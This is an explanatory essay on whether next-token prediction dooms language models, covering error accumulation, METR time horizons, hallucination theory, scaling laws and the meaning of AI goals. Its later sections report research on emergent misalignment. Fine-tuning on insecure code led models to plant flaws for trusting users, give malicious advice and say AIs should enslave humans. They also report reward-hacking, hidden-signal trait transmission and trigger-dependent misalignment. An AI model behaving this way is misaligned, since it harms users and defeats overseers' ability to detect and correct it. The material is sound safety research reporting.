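LeCun's defenders have a good reason to doubt that a language model can correct itself. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong from the time of GPT-4, quotes a commenter called Razied, who points out that chess books almost never contain the claim that a player has captured the queen when the queen is still on the board. A model that writes this by mistake has had almost no examples of what should come next. It continues as if the statement were true, and its later moves get worse. Razied thought that fixing this would require a collection of model mistakes with corrections, many times larger than the internet, and that such a collection was unlikely ever to exist.

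One critic in the discussion replied that models already reason step by step and sometimes correct their own wrong answers, so the chance of a correct result can rise as the text gets longer, which the formula rules out. Razied answered with a second argument from probability theory. If a model's distribution differs at all from that of human text, its typical output becomes exponentially less probable, under the human distribution, than typical human text of the same length. A long output must therefore put the model in situations that its training never covered.

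The essay's author accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion. Any two distributions over long texts move apart like this, and an improbable text can still be true and sensible. Razied also assumed that models learn only from human text. Reinforcement learning trains them on their own replies, including mistakes, so they can learn what to do after a mistake without anyone collecting the huge set of corrections that Razied had in mind.

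Sinha and colleagues tested how models respond to their own errors. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no outside knowledge or planning. Most models were nearly perfect at the first step. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

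To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to vary the share of wrong totals in it. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, which is the effect Razied described. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they also got worse when it contained some.

Earlier errors did not make later ones more likely in Qwen3's "thinking" models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains a model to get the task right instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. Another possible reason is that the software removes old reasoning from the history, so the model works out each turn from scratch.

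Thinking models could also do far more in a single turn. The researchers measured how many additions each model could do with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If GPT-5 made errors at a constant rate and never recovered from one, its result would imply an error rate of about 0.01 per cent per addition. That is far below the 1 per cent in the usual illustration of LeCun's formula, though the task was simple and the models date from 2025.

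### Errors that training causes

LeCun's argument assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token well but makes errors as it writes. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) distinguish this from a failure during training, where the model never learns the right method. The cause is *teacher forcing*, the standard practice of training a model to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens, even where the model would have written different ones.

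The example is a graph in which several arms lead out from a central point. The model is given all the connections and has to write the path from the centre to a given end point. The first step is hard because the model has to look ahead to find which arm leads to that end point. Every later step is easy given the earlier ones, because the model only has to find the next point on the same arm.

Teacher forcing always supplies those earlier steps, so the model can get nearly every token right by following connections and never learns to look ahead. When it has to write the path alone, it has no good way to choose the first step, and with five arms a random choice is right a fifth of the time.

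The decisive error in this task comes at the first step, and a longer path doesn't make it more likely, so errors don't build up. Retrying helps if someone can check the answer, but the ability to correct its own mistakes doesn't help a model choose the right arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the problem extends to other tasks that need planning, such as writing a story, but they demonstrate it only on these graphs. Their result also concerns teacher forcing, which is only the first part of how developers train current assistants.

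### What a minimal loss guarantees

A theorem in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) suggests that errors need not build up. Cao and Vempala consider a tester that reads some real text followed by $k$ more tokens and judges whether those tokens continue the real document or come from a model. The tester's *advantage* is the difference between how often it flags the model's tokens and how often it flags the real ones. Cao and Vempala prove that minimising the ordinary next-token loss yields a model against which no tester of limited size has more than a small advantage.

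The proof turns any successful tester into a way to improve the model. If a tester has advantage $\alpha$, one can lower the probability of every continuation it flags by a factor of $e^{-\alpha}$ and rescale the rest (here $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718). This reduces the average loss per token by at least

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4k}.$$

So if no slightly larger model can reduce the loss by that much, no such tester exists. This holds without anyone having to build the tester. Training on single tokens therefore also controls what the model writes over longer spans, and longer documents don't require a larger model.

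The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to chatbots. It covers recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's language models, and it assumes that training finds the lowest loss available to a network of a given size. For a tester with an advantage of 0.1 over 100 tokens, the formula gives a possible improvement in loss of only 0.000025 per token, so training that falls slightly short of that minimum could leave a model with noticeable faults.

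Another limit of the theorem matters more for LeCun's argument. Every test begins with real text, so the theorem covers only the next $k$ tokens after a passage from the training distribution. It does not cover what a model writes once its context contains many more than $k$ tokens of its own output. Since the model matches its training text, it will also reproduce the errors that are common in that text.

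Some prompts are also too hard for any fast model. Cao and Vempala give the example "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A tester can check the answer by multiplying, but most experts believe that finding the factors of a very large number is infeasible. The theorem allows for this because its bound on the model's running time grows exponentially with $k$. As with the graphs, a model that fails such a prompt fails because the answer is hard to find, even if it is short.

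### Success on longer tasks

METR measures how well agents handle long tasks by a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a human expert would need, which is usually much longer than the agent itself works.

The first results seemed to fit LeCun's argument well. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) showed that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human matched METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive element, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25 per cent chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many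 subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k},$$

where $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, $s$ sets the scale, and $k$ describes how the failure rate changes. It is constant if $k$ is 1, rises if $k$ is larger and falls if $k$ is smaller. As Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, $k$ was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and 0.37 for humans. The difference is considerable for tasks much longer or shorter than the horizon:

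| Length of task compared with the 50% horizon | Success if $k$ = 1 | Success if $k$ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% |
| Half | 71% | 63% |
| The same | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 25% | 35% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% |

A curve of this kind can fall even if an agent does not become less likely to fail as it works. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, each task had a constant error rate, but the overall failure rate seemed to fall because almost all the longer tasks that the model completed were easy. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Hamilton's curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

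Repeated runs can help separate these cases. If an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others, two runs of the same task both succeed half the time. If it has an even chance on every task, they both succeed only a quarter of the time. Zhao used this kind of agreement in METR's data and found no evidence of a falling rate. The estimates pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models in METR's older data and nine of ten in the newer data. But when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed with real people, these counts fell to three of five and none of ten.

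These estimates also assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, so Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, had to repeatedly multiply a number by one listed value and add another. The 24-step chains were the first halves of the 48-step chains. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task stopped there, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when it continued to step 48. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the difference was 31 percentage points.

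The same steps became harder because they were part of a longer task. For Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. Here $e$ grew with the length of the task, which is worse for the model than the fixed $e$ in LeCun's formula. When Zhao asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, the error rate returned to about its level on short chains, but this remedy requires someone or something to supply that value.

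The time a task takes a person is an imperfect measure of how difficult it is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

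### The argument and today's agents

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

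The exact horizons are uncertain. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95 per cent interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. The November update uses longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. Even if the November horizon were less than half as long, it would be more than two working days.

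This is hard to reconcile with permanent, independent errors. If an agent wrote a million tokens during such a task, LeCun's formula would require fewer than one error per million tokens for an even chance of success. It is much more plausible that agents make many mistakes and fix most of them. In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read agent transcripts and found that newer models were much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while an older GPT-4 agent would repeat the action that had failed.

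LeCun's argument therefore fails as a prediction that autoregressive models can't do long work. His main objection has also changed. In a debate with the Google researcher Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, he accepted that predicting tokens works for language, where a dictionary lists a finite number of words. He now sees the difficulty in the physical world, where nobody can list everything that might happen next in a video. Agents' success with software doesn't answer this objection, because code and test results are already text. In November 2025, LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to pursue other designs at a new company.

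Models are still unreliable on long tasks. A model fails about half the time on tasks at its 50 per cent horizon, and in METR's original study the horizons for 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter. For 99 per cent success, Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well give horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

Mistakes are also easier to recover from in METR's tasks, because the goals are clear and software can score the results. Kwa and colleagues found that agents struggled more where feedback was unclear or where they had to search for information. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. That result alone doesn't show whether errors accumulated or the models lacked judgement from the start. But an agent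 is unlikely to fix a mistake that neither it nor its tools can detect, so LeCun's formula may still be a reasonable approximation for work where mistakes are hard to detect.

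## What training lets us foresee, and what has come as a surprise

Proponents of the no-goals argument forecast a model's behavior from its training objective alone, while Marcus Arvan doubts that any such forecast is possible. Developers also know a model's training text and its size. Researchers have made forecasts from all three, so we can check how those turned out.

### Forecasts from the objective

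The problems an animal has to solve can tell us something about its abilities. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds each year, does better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely less on hidden food. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to language models. They predicted that a network trained on internet text would do better when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability should make no difference.

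One such task is decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Someone who knows the rule can decode a bizarre sentence as well as an ordinary one. The researchers took sentences from a news site and made improbable versions by swapping in unlikely words and shuffling the result. At temperature 0, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13 per cent of the improbable ones. When it reversed a list of words, its accuracy was 97 per cent if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53 per cent if it was an improbable one.

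Bayes' rule explains why the researchers expected this:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{cipher}) \propto P(\text{cipher} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer}).$$

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the cipher, and the second is how common the answer is as text. With a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second can't change the result. But suppose an imperfect decoder gives 0.9 to the right word and 0.1 to a wrong word that is 20 times as common. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 2, so the wrong word scores more than twice as high as the right one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a good predictor of text will tend to behave as if it did this calculation, not that the network actually does it.

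They also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally simple common ones. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong with 7/5 and 31. It also failed to decode a message in a cipher that shifts each letter by 12 places, which is far rarer online than a shift of 13. The message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

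A year later OpenAI released o1, a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that it did much better than earlier models, especially on rare tasks. But its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens for second letters, the rarer task.

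These models are old now, and the effect can't appear in the accuracy of a model that makes no mistakes. The token counts suggest that it can persist as extra work after the mistakes have gone. The forecast was good because the researchers derived it from the training objective and it held for several models and tasks. It was also modest, since they predicted only that one kind of case would be harder than another, not how often a model would fail at either.

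### Forecasts from the training text

If a network minimised its training loss perfectly, its probabilities would match how often each token follows a given string in the training text. Researchers call these frequencies the *empirical next-token distribution*.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared how often each token follows a given string in the training data with the predictions of Pythia, a family of open base models whose training text is public. It used total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. For 20 per cent of the test strings, the distance was at most 0.0056. Agreement generally improved with model size and length of training.

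That 20 per cent comes from a sample in which Izzo deliberately included many repeated strings, because almost every string of 20 or more tokens occurs only once in the training text. The figure is therefore not a share of ordinary text. The best matches were mainly computer code and other boilerplate that appears thousands or millions of times with the same continuation.

Some of the mismatches were strings that occur only once or twice. The phrase "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" appears once, so the empirical distribution gives all its probability to whatever came next in that one document. The model spreads its probability over many continuations, which is more sensible. As Aboulalaâ explains, a model that reproduced the empirical distribution would give zero probability to any new text. A network can handle new text because it represents similar contexts in similar ways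 and can apply what it learned from one to another.

The other group consists of strings that occur more than 10,000 times and have many possible continuations. Even with this many examples, the model's probabilities were often far from the observed ones. In the largest model, the more uncertain the continuation of a frequent string was, the worse the match tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.81). Longer contexts reduced the problem. Izzo also compared models trained on the same text in different orders. The larger models' probabilities differed less from one another than from the training text, so much of the mismatch comes from how such networks learn rather than from chance.

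This makes the training text a good guide to some of a base model's behaviour, but mostly in cases the text already covers. Izzo tested only next-token predictions for strings that appear in the training text. A new situation has no occurrences in the text to count, so the forecast depends on how the network generalises. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models, and none of the Pythia models has had post-training.

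### Why a good predictor invents facts

Theory can also predict a kind of failure called *hallucination*, in which a model states something plausible but false. Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a good predictor of text must sometimes hallucinate, even if everything in its training text is true.

*Calibration* means that probabilities match frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala treat a text generator as calibrated if the facts it states with a given probability turn up about that often in real text. Next-token training pushes a model towards calibration, because a model whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low could reduce its loss by rescaling them.

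The theorem covers arbitrary facts that can't be worked out from a rule, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. It uses an old statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate. If a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's log are species that appear in it only once, about a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet in the log. Similarly, the share of facts that occur once in the training text estimates how often real text will state a fact that isn't in the training text. A calibrated model must assign about that much probability to unseen statements. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

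In its simplest form, the bound is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge M - C - \frac{300F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents, each with one fact, $M$ is the number of facts that occur exactly once, divided by $n$, and $C$ is the degree of miscalibration. $F$ is the number of true facts of the relevant kind, and $H$ is the number of similar false statements. The bound holds for at least 99 per cent of training sets if unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true.

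Suppose a million documents contain 200,000 facts that occur only once, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every truth. Then $M$ is 0.20, the third term is 0.0003 and the last is 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 19 per cent of the time when it generates facts of this kind. If its miscalibration is 0.15, the minimum falls to about 4 per cent.

The formula is useless for some ordinary facts. A birthday has only 364 wrong alternatives, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is below zero. *Innovation* (2026) points out another weakness. Under a weaker assumption about how probable individual facts are, the error term grows with the size of the training text and eventually makes the bound uninformative.

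*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower limit on how often a base model will get facts such as birthdays wrong. A model that generates only true statements could also be used to tell true statements from false ones, so generating must be at least as hard as classifying. The paper shows that the rate of false output is at least about twice the error rate on a suitable classification test, less some small terms. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

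Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied how often facts were repeated in training to test the effect on hallucination. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the previous one, on facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate went from about 0 to about 50 per cent. Repeating as little as 5 per cent of the training examples, which deliberately made the models overconfident about those facts, cut hallucination by up to 40 per cent. In tests that included fine-tuned language models, the reduction was significant in six of eight set-ups.

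The theory also implies that some hallucinations are not statistically necessary. Most published articles are mentioned many times online, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. There is none for arithmetic errors either. When models make these mistakes, the cause must be something else, such as a network with too little capacity to store so many titles.

Post-training can reduce hallucination because an assistant doesn't have to match the distribution of human text and can say "I don't know". For this reason, OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. GPT-4 became less calibrated after reinforcement learning, as Kalai and Vempala's trade-off would suggest, though the measurement used multiple-choice questions rather than the model's own statements.

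However, developers often reward guessing. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right raises the expected score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in Nature in April 2026, reports an attempt to reduce wrong answers by having models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49 to 42 per cent, so it would have looked worse on an ordinary leaderboard. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, however, the method raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28. Those figures imply that the share of questions it answered wrongly fell from about 44 to 14 per cent.

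### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

The training loss itself is one of the most predictable things about a language model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that it falls smoothly as developers increase the size of the network, the amount of text and the amount of computation $C$. When the other two are not the limiting factor, the loss is roughly proportional to

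$$C^{-0.05},$$

so ten times as much computation reduces it by about 11 per cent. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes forecasting that model's final loss accurately from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

The abilities people want from a model can be harder to predict than its loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the smooth loss curve with the uneven arrival of particular abilities. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8 per cent right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80 per cent. Someone who had seen only the smaller models would have had little reason to expect 80 per cent. The paper adds that a developer may not even know which abilities to test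 for, because people can ask a language model to do almost anything.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many such cases under the name *emergent abilities*, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often comes from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to get ten tokens right, with the same independent chance of success on each:

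| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |

The left-hand column could rise steadily from one model to the next while the right-hand column stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jump became a smooth improvement. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, one that required an exact match and one that marked multiple-choice answers as either right or wrong.

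This is a good explanation for many of the jumps, but the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because a user who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from an answer with most of its digits right. The explanation also doesn't cover every case. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported that, even when they used continuous scores, performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the training loss fell below a certain value, and then improved.

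One common way to forecast a larger model's score before training it is to forecast its loss on the right answers, then use earlier models to convert that loss into accuracy. Meta did this for a test of school science questions, according to its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models. The forecast spanned four orders of magnitude in computation and only slightly underestimated the largest model's score.

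Predicting performance on particular tasks doesn't always work so well. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced part of the difficulty to multiple-choice tests, where accuracy depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A model can become more confident in the right answer and still choose a wrong one whose probability has risen more. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published results and found that performance closely followed a simple scaling trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly minor changes, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could alter the trend completely.

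Forecasting AI progress as a whole presents the same problem, and forecasters must also guess how much developers will spend and what new methods they will find. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of such forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction in other fields, did worst, along with the public. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected models to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 per cent by September.

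Todd's review measures how well people predicted the pace of change, so it isn't a direct test of scaling laws. It does count against any reassurance that depends on knowing roughly when an ability will arrive. Most of the errors were in the same direction, so forecasters can try to correct for them, but they can't do this for a behaviour nobody has thought of.

### Insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an effect of this kind, which they first reported in February 2025. They had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, using 6,000 requests for programming help that didn't mention security. Every answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, and none pointed the flaw out.

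As expected, the model learned to write bad code, and did so more than 80 per cent of the time on new programming tasks. Its other behaviour was expected to stay the same, but it also gave malicious advice, praised Nazi ideology and said that AIs should enslave humans, in reply to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

The researchers measured this misalignment with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They sampled answers to each question at temperature 1, and another model scored every answer for harm and coherence, so that incoherent answers would not count as misaligned. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1, a later model, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

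The researchers chose those eight questions, and their choice affected the rate. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6 per cent on a broader set of 48 questions, which Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The answers became worse when a question resembled the training data, for example by asking for a reply in the form of computer code. Both rates therefore apply only to the questions used, and they don't measure how often such a model would cause harm in use.

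A control model trained in much the same way on secure code did not become misaligned, so the cause was not fine-tuning on code in general. A second control learned from the same insecure answers, but the users in its training data asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class, and it did not become misaligned either. A third, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so without becoming broadly malicious, whereas the insecure-code model usually still refused such requests.

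In the teaching version, the model learned to write the same code, and only the reason for writing it changed. Betley and colleagues infer that what matters is the intent the training data seems to show. An assistant behaves badly if it plants a flaw in a trusting user's code, but not if it supplies a flawed example on request.

Betley and colleagues write that their findings surprised even researchers in the field. Other teams soon found the same effect after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Betley and colleagues also produced it with lists of numbers generated by a model that had been told to be evil. The lists often included numbers such as 666 and 911.

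*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in Nature in April 2026, describes an experiment with a GPT-4.1 model that insecure code had made misaligned. The researchers had the model produce number sequences and discarded any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, which a reader could notice. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. This is a serious problem for foreseeability, because someone who inspected every line of the remaining data would have found only numbers.

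### Explanations after the fact

Researchers have since found structures inside models that help explain the insecure-code result. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared models before and after narrow training, using a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into recognisable features. Several of the features that grew stronger correspond to misaligned characters, and one, a "toxic persona", had a particularly large effect. Strengthening it made a model more misaligned and suppressing it did the opposite. A small amount of further training on harmless examples could reverse the misalignment, even if the examples had nothing to do with ethics. (The wider view that a language model plays characters belongs with the question of goals.)

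Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for the origin of such features in a million web documents (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). The documents that activated them most included many stories about villains, domination and harmful power. On this account, the base model learned from human writing what malicious characters are like, and the insecure code made that knowledge more active.

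Nadaf tested whether the structure exists before the narrow training begins. He gave an open model with 14 billion parameters the same reply twice, once after instructions that described a reckless speaker and once after instructions that described a careful one. Since the reply was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, including code. When Nadaf blocked this shared pattern throughout training on bad data, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the shared pattern to the original model, without any training on bad data, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

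Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may prevent the model from learning what the training data teaches, and not just stop that learning from spreading. The experiment used a single model. In a separate test on that model, insecure code led to misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of cases and the teaching version in 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, so the contrast Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o did not appear.

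A rival explanation, suggested by the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that narrow training erodes the good behaviour that post-training added. This can't fully explain the effect, because Betley and colleagues found it in a base model, which has had no such post-training. They had to put their questions inside a programming task, since the base model answered everything with code, and they warn that this makes it harder to tell insecure code from malice. One answer, for instance, was a line of code that would display "join my cult".

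Better explanations might let developers anticipate the surprise. Nadaf measured the direction of the first training step and found that it predicted fairly well how far the model would later shift towards misaligned answers on each question (correlations of 0.77 to 0.80). However, most of this predictive power reflected how easily any training, including the teaching version, could move the model's answers to a question. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) instead asks whether the spread would look surprising if we measured how similar two subjects are in the base model, rather than how similar they seem to us.

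### Next-token prediction or learning in general?

In the insecure-code experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned their models on example answers, which is next-token training on a small and carefully chosen text. The objective was the same for secure code, insecure code and the teaching version, but only the insecure code produced a model that recommended enslaving humanity. If the same objective can lead to such different conduct, we can't rule out any of that conduct just by knowing the objective, and the no-goals argument requires that we can.

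Next-token prediction isn't necessarily the cause. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning produced the same broad misalignment, including cases where a model had learned to exploit loopholes in its reward and one where the rewards involved no harmful content. Those models had all begun with next-token training, so the villains could still have come from human text. But a narrow lesson later spread to unrelated situations without a next-token objective.

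Systems that have never predicted text can surprise their developers in a similar way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play a simple video game in which a coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, and the agents had learned to go right.

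Kalai and colleagues point out that their result on hallucination applies to any method of fitting a model to the distribution of language, whether or not it works one word at a time. Producing language one word at a time is also not unique to models, since people speak that way. Of the forecasts and surprises covered here, the sensitivity to probable answers is most closely connected to next-word prediction, and McCoy and colleagues predicted it.

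In each of these surprises, the training data fitted more than one lesson, and the network learned one that the developers hadn't intended. This is close to Arvan's argument that infinitely many rules fit any finite set of tests. But training doesn't pick among those rules at random. *Knowingly Wrong* reports that models trained on different kinds of bad advice ended up with nearly the same internal change, and one research group argues that training arrives at general bad behaviour more easily than at bad behaviour confined to a single subject. If so, researchers could find out which lessons networks tend to learn when the data fit several, and base forecasts on that.

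Arvan's own example, a model that behaves well until some condition is met, is harder to deal with. *Knowingly Wrong* also describes work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) on several ways of preventing emergent misalignment, such as mixing harmless examples into the training data or adding harmless training afterwards. The treated models passed general tests but were still misaligned when a prompt resembled the original bad data.

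## Whether a system trained to predict text can have goals

The no-goals argument rests on the claim that a system trained only to predict text has no desires or intentions. Assistants and agents have also had other training, but the claim could still be true of base models, and some people think it remains true after post-training. The claim is hard to test because people use "goal" in at least three ways.

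### Three meanings of "goal"

A *design goal* is what a designer or a training process selected a system to do. A base model's design goal is to give high probability to the token that comes next.

An *ascribed goal* is an aim we attribute to a system because it helps us predict what the system will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the *intentional stance*. We assume that the system has certain beliefs and desires, work out what a rational agent with them would do, and expect the system to do it. One of his main examples was a chess computer. An opponent who doesn't understand its electronics or program can still predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win. Dennett held that anything we can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires, because being predictable in this way is all there is to having them.

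Many people think that having a goal takes more than behaving as if one had it. A program that looked up its moves in an enormous table, with a good reply to every possible position, would play just like a chess engine without calculating any of them. A system has an *internal goal*, in this stricter sense, if it contains a representation of some outcome and uses it to choose steps that lead there.

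| System | Design goal | Does an ascribed goal help us predict it? | Does it have an internal goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Keep the room at a set temperature | Barely, since "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees" works just as well | Hardly, since it stores a target but never compares ways of reaching it |
| Chess engine | Win games | Yes | Yes, since it searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to |
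| Base model continuing a villain's speech | Predict the next token | Yes, but the goal is the villain's | Unclear without looking inside the network |
| Post-trained agent repairing software | Produce code that works and replies that people rate highly | Yes | In its written plans, yes; inside the network, partly unknown |

When a language model is writing a villain's speech about how he will poison the king, we can guess much of what comes next by assuming that the villain wants the throne. But if someone adds "The curtain falls" and the headline of a newspaper review, the same model will write the review, and the villain's goal will no longer shape what it writes.

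The repair agent's goal lasts longer. When a test fails, the agent reads the error message, edits a file and runs the test again. If a program it needs is missing, it installs the program or finds a way to do without it. Someone who assumes the agent is trying to make the tests pass will predict all of this, including how it responds to obstacles nobody planned for.

This matters for premise 3 of the no-goals argument, that only something with goals of its own can act against people. An agent with only an ascribed goal can still do harm if it keeps finding ways around obstacles and a person is the obstacle, whether or not it really wants anything. Internal goals matter because, if a network contains one, we may be able to predict from it what the system will do in situations where nobody has observed it.

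### Goals in the text rather than the model

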